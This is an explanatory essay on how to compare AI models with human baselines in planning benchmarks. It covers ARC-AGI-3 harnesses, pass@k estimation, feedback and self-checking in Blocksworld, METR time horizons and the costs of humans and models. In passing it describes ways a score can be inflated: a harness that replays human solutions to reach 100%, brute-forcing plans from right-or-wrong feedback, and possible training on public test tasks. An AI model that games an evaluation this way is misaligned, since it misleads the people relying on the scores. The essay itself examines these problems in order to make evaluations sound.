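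In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) correctly attributes the 37-point difference between Astra's two scores to the surrounding software, but leaves out how much the models themselves had improved. The adapter lets a model keep what it has learned about a game, but the model still has to learn it. GPT-5.6 Sol, with much the same help in July, reached only 38.3% on easier games. Official scores without the adapter also rose, from 0.5% for the best model in March to 30.2% for Opus 5 in July and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

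### Should a test preserve what a model was thinking?

A plain, standard harness gives every provider the same treatment. Each provider designs its own adapter, so a difference between two adapter scores may reflect the companies' engineering as well as their models. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that an adapter preserves, so they can't check exactly what help the model received. *ARC-AGI-3* compares using the standard harness to testing a person who walks into the testing center with no preparation, and argues that a generally intelligent system should not need special software for each new task.

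A model still has some memory in the standard harness, because it can write down whatever it thinks will matter later. Deciding what to record is part of working on any long task, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do it well. On this view, a model that fails because it took poor notes has a real weakness, which preserving all its reasoning would hide.

But no human participant had to work this way. People came to the testing center without preparation, but once there they remembered what they had done and why. To put people in the same position as a model in the standard harness, the foundation would have had to run each game as a relay, with a new player making each move after reading notes left by earlier players. People might still complete some games, but they would surely need more actions, which would make the human baseline much easier to beat.

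The same setup can also be harder for some models than for others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness differs from the conditions they were trained in. The gap between the two scores ranges from about 17 points for Claude Fable 5.2 to 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that some models depend on this kind of memory much more than others. The ranking with the standard harness may therefore partly reflect how each company trains its models to keep notes.

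The adapter is the better match for comparing models with the people in San Francisco. It restores something every participant had and provides no information about the games. It somewhat favors models, because they can refer back to exact text, while people forget details and had no notebook. Nobody knows how much a notebook would have improved the human scores, but it might have helped most on later levels, which combine rules that players learned earlier. The standard score still shows how well models can work from their own notes, but it has no human baseline.

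### Separating memory from advice

Calling both an adapter and the Duke team's software a "harness" makes them sound like the same kind of help. It is more useful to ask what would give a person equivalent help.

| Harness | What the model gets | Equivalent help for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chose to keep | A notepad, with no other memory of earlier turns |
| Provider adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with summaries of long conversations | Ordinary memory, but more exact |
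| Duke | A full record of the game and Python to search it | A recording of the game and a computer |
| Schema | A method for turning the rules into a program and planning with it | A computer, programming skills and a coach |
| Human replay | Solutions recorded from human play | An answer sheet |

The last row describes a real demonstration reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying what people had done, without any planning. It built the harness to show why scores on public games should not count.

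Schema is a harder case. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and then plan inside it. They report about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the higher score, which accounts for some of these results. Even allowing for this, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the 38.3% it had achieved with memory alone.

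Schema gives the model a way to find a game's rules, though not the rules themselves, and finding them is much of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. A human participant given the same advice and a laptop before playing would no longer be an untrained player. Several other systems use similar methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 99% to 100% on the public games for Tycho, Retrodict and baseline1. Before each new action, Retrodict makes the model show that its guess about the rules fits everything it has seen so far. This is good scientific practice, but a person chose it and built it into the software.

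General tools can also create a mismatch between models and people. In *Continual Harness*, Karten tested agents that could run code, save files and build up skills as they played. The agents received no rules, source code, scoring method or other special information about the games. This setup avoids task-specific help by any reasonable standard, and it would be a fair way to measure what such an agent can do in practice. But the human baseline comes from people without computers. A model that simulates a thousand moves in code and then makes ten has used ten actions by ARC-AGI-3's count, while a participant who wanted to try those thousand moves would have had to imagine them or use counted actions.

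The ARC Prize competition, where entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, shows how much tools and preparation can help a weaker model. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to "The Duck", a small open model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder reports 75.56 on the public leaderboard for a compressed open model on a single graphics card. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness, although the two may not have played the same games. Frieder's agent could write and reuse code, and one of the entries used a model Frieder had trained further on recordings of earlier play.

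These results are good evidence about complete systems, and the fair comparison for them is a human baseline from people who also had a computer, a notebook and time to practice on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 has no such baseline. Its existing baseline comes from first-time players who had only a screen and their own memory. The closest available match is the score of a model with an adapter but no code or advice. Even for that score, testers can't fully rule out extra tools, because *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a provider could be running its own tools behind the interface.

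## Repeated attempts, feedback and revision

Memory and tools help a planner more when the planner gets another chance. Reports often use "iteration" for any of four procedures that help a planner to very different degrees.

| Procedure | What reaches the planner from outside | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Private drafting | Nothing | Working on paper and handing in one plan |
| Independent attempts | Nothing, since each attempt starts from scratch | Several people who each hand in one plan |
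| Attempts with feedback | A message after each failed plan | One person who hands in a plan, gets a message and tries again |
| Acting step by step | The new state after every action | Moving real blocks and seeing what happens |

The Blocksworld participants drafted their plans privately. GPT-4 produced its 41 repaired plans through attempts with feedback, and both people and models act step by step in ARC-AGI-3. Many systems combine several of these procedures, so it helps to ask what information the planner received before producing the scored plan.

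### Counting several attempts with pass@k

Researchers usually score independent attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts do not affect one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 34% success rate per attempt, close to GPT-4's in the Blocksworld study, would have about an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.66⁵) of producing at least one valid plan in five independent attempts. The human baseline of 78% allows each person only one plan. By the same formula, a group of five people would have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one valid plan.

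In practice, testers don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The tester generates *n* answers to a problem, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* correct ones and calculates

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 17 of 50 plans are correct, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 237,336 / 2,118,760, or 88.8%.

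Putting *c*/*n* into the simpler formula instead gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the tester makes two, so the true pass@2 is 75%. The tester will get no correct plans a quarter of the time, one correct plan half the time and two a quarter of the time. For these outcomes, the simpler formula gives 0%, 75% and 100%, a weighted average of 62.5%. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, a weighted average of 75%.

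A larger error comes from applying the formula to an average over many problems. If GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems every time and the rest never, its score after five attempts would still be 34%. The 87.5% figure is therefore a ceiling, which independent attempts reach only if every problem is equally hard for the model. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40% with one plan, so the formula predicts more than 99.9% after 15 attempts. It actually solved 68% after 15 attempts and 72% after 25. Testers should estimate pass@k separately for each problem and then take the average.

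Extra attempts are also useless if they are all the same. At temperature 0, which Valmeekam and colleagues used in the original study, five runs of GPT-4 would have produced the same plan. Some models vary slightly even at this setting, but testers who want different plans normally raise the temperature. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because only one of the 100 had to be right.

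Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of *k* answers, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. One version of their programming model, Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer each. With 100 answers per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose, but only 44.5% when they chose the answer the model gave the highest average probability. The same problem appears in GPT-4's Blocksworld results, where choosing the most common of 15 plans gave 42%, hardly better than the 40% for a single plan.

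A validator can act as the oracle in Blocksworld because the rules determine whether a plan works. A person planning a holiday has no such program. If a model offers five itineraries and only one is good, pass@5 counts that as a success, even though the user still has to find the good one.

The formula fits repeated human attempts even less well, because people remember what they tried. Someone who has just failed may avoid the same mistake, or may keep returning to the same bad idea. In LeGris and colleagues' study of ARC puzzles, the average success rate rose from 47.8% with one try to 64.2% with three. Independent tries with equal chances would have given about 86%. The participants differed greatly in ability and the puzzles in difficulty, so memory may not be the main reason for the shortfall. But because people remember earlier tries, one person's three tries are a poor match for three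 fresh runs of a model, and three people with one try each would be closer.

### How much feedback reveals

Feedback can range from a single word to a full account of what the plan would do. Take the three-block problem again, with C on A, B on the table and a goal of A on B on C. Suppose a planner submits these six steps:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.
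6. Stack B on C.

Step 5 is illegal because A is now on top of B. With three blocks, there are 18 conceivable actions: three ways to pick up a block, three to put one down, six to stack and six to unstack. If the planner keeps step 1, there are 18⁵ = 1,889,568 ways to fill the other five steps, nearly all of them illegal. The table shows how many of these combinations each kind of feedback rules out for a planner who knows the rules but does not recheck the earlier steps.

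| Feedback | Content | Plans ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 |
| Right or wrong | The plan is invalid | 1 |
| First broken rule | Step 5 fails because B is not clear | 90 |
| Full resulting states | The position of every block after steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1,667,268 |

The figure is 90 because five of the 18 actions require B to be clear, and any of the 18 could follow each of them. The full states rule out far more, about 88% of the total, because they show which actions are legal at each step. Only three are legal at each of steps 2, 3 and 4, and two at step 5.

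These numbers mostly measure how much work the feedback saves a planner in keeping track of the blocks. A person who redraws the blocks correctly after every step can work out everything in the last row without feedback, so detailed messages should help most when a planner has lost track of the position. None of the messages identifies the real mistake, which was to pick up A at step 3 instead of B. A planner might also leave that mistake in place and recover by taking A off B and rebuilding the tower. The resulting ten-step plan would be valid, so it would get full marks on a test that accepts any valid plan.

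Even right-or-wrong feedback can replace planning if the solver gets enough attempts. The starting position allows 142 legal six-step sequences, and only one reaches the goal. A program that tried them in random order, without any information about the goal, would need about 72 tries on average. A score obtained with this kind of feedback therefore means little without the number of submissions.

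### When the person giving feedback does the planning

A helpful person who saw the faulty plan might reply that B has to go on C before A goes on B. That order is the only difficult part of the problem, so the model would then have to do little more than write out the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues worried about this Clever Hans effect.

Much smaller cues can have some of the same effect. If a tester asks "Are you sure?" only when a plan is wrong, the tester reveals that it is wrong. Stopping as soon as a plan works also helps the model, because the tester has then picked out the correct plan, which the model might not have been able to do. Testers could remove both cues by asking the same question after every plan and scoring whatever plan the model has after a fixed number of rounds.

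An automatic validator tells the planner when a plan is wrong and often why, without giving hints about the solution. A fair test with feedback would send human participants the same messages, in words they understand. It could use an online form like the one in the Blocksworld study, because an experimenter watching in person may give unintended hints, such as frowning at a bad move.

### Can a model check its own plans?

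Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could find its own mistakes reliably enough to reduce the need for a validator. GPT-4 wrote plans and, in separate calls, checked them. When it rejected a plan, the researchers added its criticism and all the earlier plans to the prompt and asked for another. They compared this method with feedback from the validator VAL and with fresh attempts that included no record of earlier failures.

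| Procedure | Blocksworld problems solved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| One plan | 40 |
| GPT-4 checks its own plans | 55 |
| VAL reports only that the plan is wrong | 60 |
| 15 fresh attempts, with VAL picking out a valid plan | 68 |
| VAL reports every error | 83 |
| VAL reports the first error | 87 |

Self-checking raised GPT-4's score by 15 points on one task but lowered it on the other three, compared with submitting its first answer. In graph coloring, where the solver colors the points of a network so that no two connected points match, its score fell from 16% to 2%, partly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. It approved 19% of invalid Blocksworld plans and rejected 15% of valid ones.

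Stechly and colleagues concluded that feedback helps mostly by providing enough guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the criticism matters little. Their graph coloring results support this, but their Blocksworld results do not. In graph coloring, GPT-4 solved between 34% and 40% of problems whether it got detailed feedback, a bare rejection or 15 fresh attempts. In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score 27 points above that for a bare rejection, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 100 problems. In the earlier experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, the same gap was 12 points on 50 problems and could have been due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that the content of feedback does matter in Blocksworld, where a common mistake is to lose track of the blocks.

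The pessimism about self-checking was partly due to the model and the prompt. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with 16 solved examples in the planning prompt. They told the model to go through its plan one action at a time, look up the preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state. The model could revise its plan up to ten times and stopped when it judged the plan correct.

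On the 600 original Blocksworld problems, this raised its score from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, it scored 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with an external validator. On a set of slightly larger problems, the full instructions raised its score from about 56% to 79.5%, while a prompt that only told it to verify the plan by reasoning through it raised the score to 57.5%. In effect, the full instructions made the model produce its own version of the most informative feedback in the table above.

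Gemini received no outside feedback while revising, so this was private drafting, regardless of the number of calls. The closest human equivalent is a person who can check a plan on paper before submitting it, which is roughly what the Blocksworld participants could do. Gemini's 85.5% is therefore a fairer match for their 78% than GPT-4's score with VAL, although the participants saw one solved example and Gemini saw 16. Reliable feedback is of limited use to a planner that can't produce a better plan. On disguised Blocksworld, self-checking raised Gemini's score from 22.3% to 35.2%, and the external validator raised it only to 37.3%.

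Reasoning models still gain from outside checks. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 problems from five planning domains. After a failed plan, the model received VAL's diagnosis and tried again, for up to three rounds.

| Model size | One response | With VAL's feedback | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.4% | 13.6% | 4% |
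| 14 billion parameters | 54.8% | 83.2% | 63% |
| 32 billion parameters | 82.8% | 92.6% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The smallest model hardly benefited from the feedback, while the larger ones repaired more than half of their failures. Extra rounds can therefore widen the gap between a weak planner and a middling one. The same may be true for people, so participants' scores could vary more in a human baseline with feedback than they did in the single-submission baseline. No study has yet tested people on Blocksworld with a validator.

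### Planning one action at a time

Feedback on a whole plan arrives after the planner has finished it. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better when it can see the result of each action. They built PyPDDLEngine, a program that simulates a planning problem and lets a model see the current state, list the legal actions, carry out one action, review its past actions, check a finished plan or return to the start.

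Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, attempted 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions, with three minutes for each. In one condition it worked step by step in PyPDDLEngine and could reset at any time, and in the other it wrote complete plans directly. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, had the same time limit.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solution |
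|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 65 of 102 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Step by step, with resets | 68 of 102 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 of 102 (85.3%) | None |

Step-by-step planning used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution and solved three more problems. Göbel and colleagues ran each method once per problem, so a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

The 63.7% score for "direct" planning reflects repeated independent attempts checked by a validator, not a single plan. When a plan failed validation, the software discarded it and asked the model to start again, with no record of the failure, until a plan passed or time ran out. The model made a median of two attempts on the problems it solved and 15 on those it did not. Watching each action worked about as well as making these repeated attempts, but the paper does not report how often the first attempt succeeded, so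 the experiment does not show how much either method improves on a single plan.

Göbel and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step feedback did so little because it showed whether an action was legal but not whether it brought the goal closer. The model had to judge its own progress and sometimes misjudged it. It gave up on six problems as unsolvable, although direct planning solved four of them. OpenAI's o1-preview made a similar mistake in 2024, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. It declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible when random strings replaced the names in Blocksworld. It also produced full plans for 54% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems that the researchers had made impossible.

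The time limit probably mattered too. Each action required a separate call to PyPDDLEngine, and some plans in this set run to hundreds of actions. A model that writes out a whole plan at once can make more attempts within the limit.

To match the step-by-step condition, people would need blocks to move, on a table or on a screen, and a way to start over. Claude gained little from this condition, but people may gain more. In the trip-planning experiment, people who could move cards around did much better than those who could only look at a list, although that was a different kind of task.

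### Revision inside a single response

In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 could correct a plan only in a later message. A reasoning model can revise its plan before it submits anything, so the number of submissions no longer shows how much revision took place. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single planning task. At ten tokens a step, that is enough to write a 16-step plan about 400 times.

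Researchers have found complete drafts inside these responses. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study of puzzles, extracted the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while reasoning and ran each one through a simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On somewhat harder puzzles, it usually went through wrong solutions first and reached the correct one late. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution.

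Xu and colleagues followed the drafts more closely. When a model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", their software paused it and had it write out its current plan on a separate branch. VAL checked that plan. The software then deleted the branch and let the model continue from where it had stopped. The model never saw the result, so the checks did not influence its answer.

The models revised less than their "waits" might suggest. After a draft that broke a rule, the next draft changed the existing steps only 32% to 37% of the time, depending on the model. Revision also sometimes did harm. The largest model failed on 86 of the 500 problems, and in 29 of those cases it had already written a valid plan and then replaced it. Of these 29 cases, 27 came from Miconic, a domain about carrying passengers in an elevator, so the problem may be specific to one kind of task. When the software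 stopped the model at its first valid draft, the model's score rose from 82.8% to 88.6%. The model received no hints about its errors, but it did get outside help in deciding when to stop.

Evidence from mathematics also suggests that a long response can contain little real correction. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) searched the reasoning of eight models for each point where the model reached an answer. A sample of 100 responses contained 426 such answers, an average of more than four each. Over 90% of the later passages only confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Several answers in one response are therefore not equivalent to several attempts. However, this method misses false starts that a model abandoned before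 it had an answer, and planning may give models more to correct than mathematics does.

Testers often can't see a model's drafts. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning private, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* mentions reports that the company threatened to cut off users who tried to extract it. Testers of such a model can see the final plan and perhaps how many tokens it took, but not how many plans the model rejected first.

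The best human match for a reasoning model's single submission is a person who has paper, can draft and check freely within the time limit, and submits one plan without feedback from a validator. The Blocksworld participants worked under nearly these conditions. A closer match for GPT-4 would be a person who has to name each step in turn and cannot revise earlier ones.

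## Matching time and money

A person with paper will usually make a better plan in an afternoon than in five minutes, so a human baseline also depends on how much time the testers allow. They can give people and models equal clock time, equal money or equal numbers of actions, or let both work until they finish, and the choice can change which planner wins.

### Four budgets, two winners

Suppose a person and a model each work on a delivery schedule, and testers score each one's best schedule so far out of 100. The person costs $50 an hour and makes 10 changes an hour. The model costs $20 an hour and makes 100 changes an hour. Neither one's score improves after eight hours. These numbers are invented.

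| Hours worked | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 |
| 8 | 80 | 50 |

| Budget for each | Person | Model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30 | 45 | Who has the better plan when time is short? |
| $100 | 30 | 50 | Who gives the better plan for the money? |
| 40 changes | 60 | At most 40 | Who makes better use of each action? |
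| Until finished | 80 | 50 | Who gets further if time and money don't matter? |

The model wins under the first two rules and the person wins under the last two. The result also depends on the size of the budget. If each had eight hours instead of two, the person would win on clock time too.

Each rule has a weakness. A model's clock time depends partly on how fast the provider's servers are, and costs change with wages and prices. Counting actions avoids both problems, which is one reason to use it in a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent player might save, and uses the number of actions to stand for all of them. That makes sense when actions are expensive or dangerous, but it leaves thinking time out of the comparison. Letting everyone finish removes deadline pressure, but someone still has to decide when a stuck planner has finished.

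### Fixed hours and fixed scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, used two of these approaches in one study. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software and research tasks. Planning is only part of this work, but the longer tasks require a lot of it, along with repeated testing and revision.

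Seven of the tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR researchers introduced in 2024. Most are optimization problems, in which the solver tries a change, measures the result and decides what to try next. Because a better score is always possible, these tasks have no clear finishing point. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

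RE-Bench gives people a fixed amount of time and measures their score. For another 97 tasks, from a set called HCAST, the researchers instead set a target score and measured how long people took to reach it.

A model that passes an RE-Bench task has done at least as well as the average person after about eight hours. The pass doesn't show how the model would compare with people who had two hours or a week. A model that makes quick progress and then stalls, like the one in the delivery example, could be well ahead of people early on and still fail the task.

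Newer models rarely fail by this standard. METR's (2026) analysis of the time estimates includes results for the five RE-Bench tasks that were still in its test suite in March. Claude Opus 4.5 passed one every time, and passed the other four in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed those four in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of its runs, respectively. All five tasks are public, so METR asked Anthropic whether the model had trained on them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR attributes the improvement to Opus 4.6 being especially good at optimization. If so, its RE-Bench results are a poor guide to how well it handles other eight-hour jobs.

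### How METR measures a time horizon

METR combines results from all its tasks into a single number, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The calculation has three steps. METR first gives every task a length in human time. It then runs the model several times on each task and records how often it passes. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

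*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

For a model with a two-hour horizon and *β* = 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The horizon at 80% reliability is therefore shorter than the horizon at 50%, and it was four to six times shorter among the models Kwa and colleagues tested.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. Many people take the name to mean that a model with a two-hour horizon works for two hours, but AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance on individual tasks varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about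 a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The method also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose roughly as assumed. Human time is therefore still useful as a common unit, but equal multiples of it do not always represent equal progress. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

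### Who set the clock

METR's human participants were contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which made them a much more specialized group than the Prolific users in the Blocksworld study. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asked them to work as quickly as possible.

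They were still newcomers to the particular tasks, which makes a large difference. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If that ratio held more widely, a two-hour task for a contractor would take someone who knew the project between 7 and 24 minutes. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

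Contractors succeeded in only 286 of the 558 recorded attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. One very slow person affects this mean less than an ordinary average.

Leaving out failures makes people look faster than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and the fourth gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. Counting the fourth person as if they had finished at 8 hours raises it to 3.7, which is probably still too low, since that person would have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that taking failures into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method underrates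 the models in this respect.

Errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody had completed a task, researchers guessed its length, and METR estimates that 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths were overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

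These two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured them precisely enough to know. The trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might affect the trend and could not be tested with the available data.

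### METR's estimates in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. The table adds the estimate for Opus 4.6 that Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
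| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three estimates date from before March, when METR corrected a calculation error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. The last interval is extremely wide because the test had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 could not do. Cotra counts 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

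The choice of tasks affects the estimated time horizon more than the shape of the fitted curve does. When METR left out the public tasks, including RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to about 7. Changing the curve's shape changed the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

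In the same update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a horizon of a week applies to self-contained software tasks with a clear test of success. A model might do much worse on a week of planning whose quality only an expert could judge.

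### What one game costs

ARC-AGI-3 makes it possible to compare costs directly, because its developer has published both what it paid people and what it spent on models. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run with the provider adapter cost $18,817, according to ARC Prize. The test covered the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps hidden but uses to test models over the internet:

$18,817 / 55 ≈ $342 per game

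This is also the cost of a playthrough if Astra played each game once. With two runs per game, a playthrough would cost $171.

People earned $14 per game in session pay, spread over about nine games, plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. They completed 42% of games, so the bonus averaged about $2 per attempt, bringing the average cost of an attempt to about $16.

| What the money buys | People | GPT-6 Astra |
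|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a game | $16 | $342 |
| One completed game | $38 | $342 |
| Ten people's attempts at one game | $163 | $342 |

Astra costs 21 times as much as a person per attempt but only nine times as much per completed game, because most human attempts fail. Hiring ten people, as the foundation did to check that a game was solvable, costs about half as much as running Astra once. Someone who needs a particular game completed can't count on the first person they hire, so the second and third rows are more useful than the first.

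The human costs could be somewhat higher. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people, or about six each rather than nine. Very short plays do not count as attempts, which may explain some of the difference. With six attempts per person, the three human costs would be $24, $56 and $235.

The human completion rate of 42% comes from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones Astra played. If only 20% of people completed a harder game, each completion would cost about $76 at nine games per session. The foundation also paid people to test games that it later rejected.

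Participation pay leaves out what the human study spent on recruitment, staff, the testing center and sessions that the foundation later excluded. Astra's bill leaves out the cost of developing the model and building the adapter. Whether to include these costs depends on the purpose. Someone choosing how to get one more game played can ignore what OpenAI has already spent on training, but an estimate of what it took to reach this level of performance has to include it.

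Human cost also depends heavily on where testers recruit. The San Francisco sessions paid about $85 an hour before bonuses, while the Blocksworld study paid $8.12 an hour online. At the Blocksworld rate, a 90-minute session would cost $12.18, or about $1.35 per game. The same people might not have taken part for that money, but the gap shows that a cost ratio is weak evidence about ability. On this evidence, people were cheaper than Astra at ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, but Astra was far more reliable and used fewer actions.

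### Scores across a range of budgets

In the delivery example, the model would score higher if the test stopped after two hours, but the person would score higher if it stopped after eight. Plotting both scores against time would show the model's early lead, the point a little after three hours where the person overtakes it, and the model's lack of progress after four hours. A reader with a deadline could then compare the scores for the time they have.

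In a November pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a program that gives an AI model additional training run faster. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up factor of about 1.8. Comparing final scores alone would show which group did better, but not how much working time the better model saved.

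The pilot also shows why a human baseline must state whether people had AI help, and from which model. The measured human time for the same level of performance on this task would be 8 hours or 4.4 hours, depending on which assistant people had. A baseline collected with AI tools can go out of date within months as the tools change.

To draw such a curve, testers have to record scores as each run spends its budget, because final scores and final bills can be misleading. With the standard harness, Astra's run at medium reasoning effort cost $48,090, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 24 points higher. On a graph, spending more would appear to make the model worse. ARC Prize explains that at higher effort, the model solved games in fewer actions and therefore needed fewer calls. The cost was a result of how well Astra played rather than a limit on it. To find out how well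 a model plays on $200 per game, testers would have to record each run's score when it had spent $200.

Evaluators also need to say when they stopped a run. To limit costs, ARC Prize ends a model's attempt at a level after five times the human baseline number of actions. This hardly affects the official score, since a level completed at that point would earn only (1/5)², or 4%. But the results can't show whether a slow model would eventually have finished.

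How testers divide a budget also changes the curve. They could spend eight hours on one long run of a model, or on eight one-hour runs and keep the best result. Restarting should help a model that tends to get stuck and hurt one that makes steady progress. As with pass@k, the best run is only useful if there is a way to identify it. The closest human match to the eight short runs is eight people working for an hour each, which tests something quite different from one person working for eight hours.

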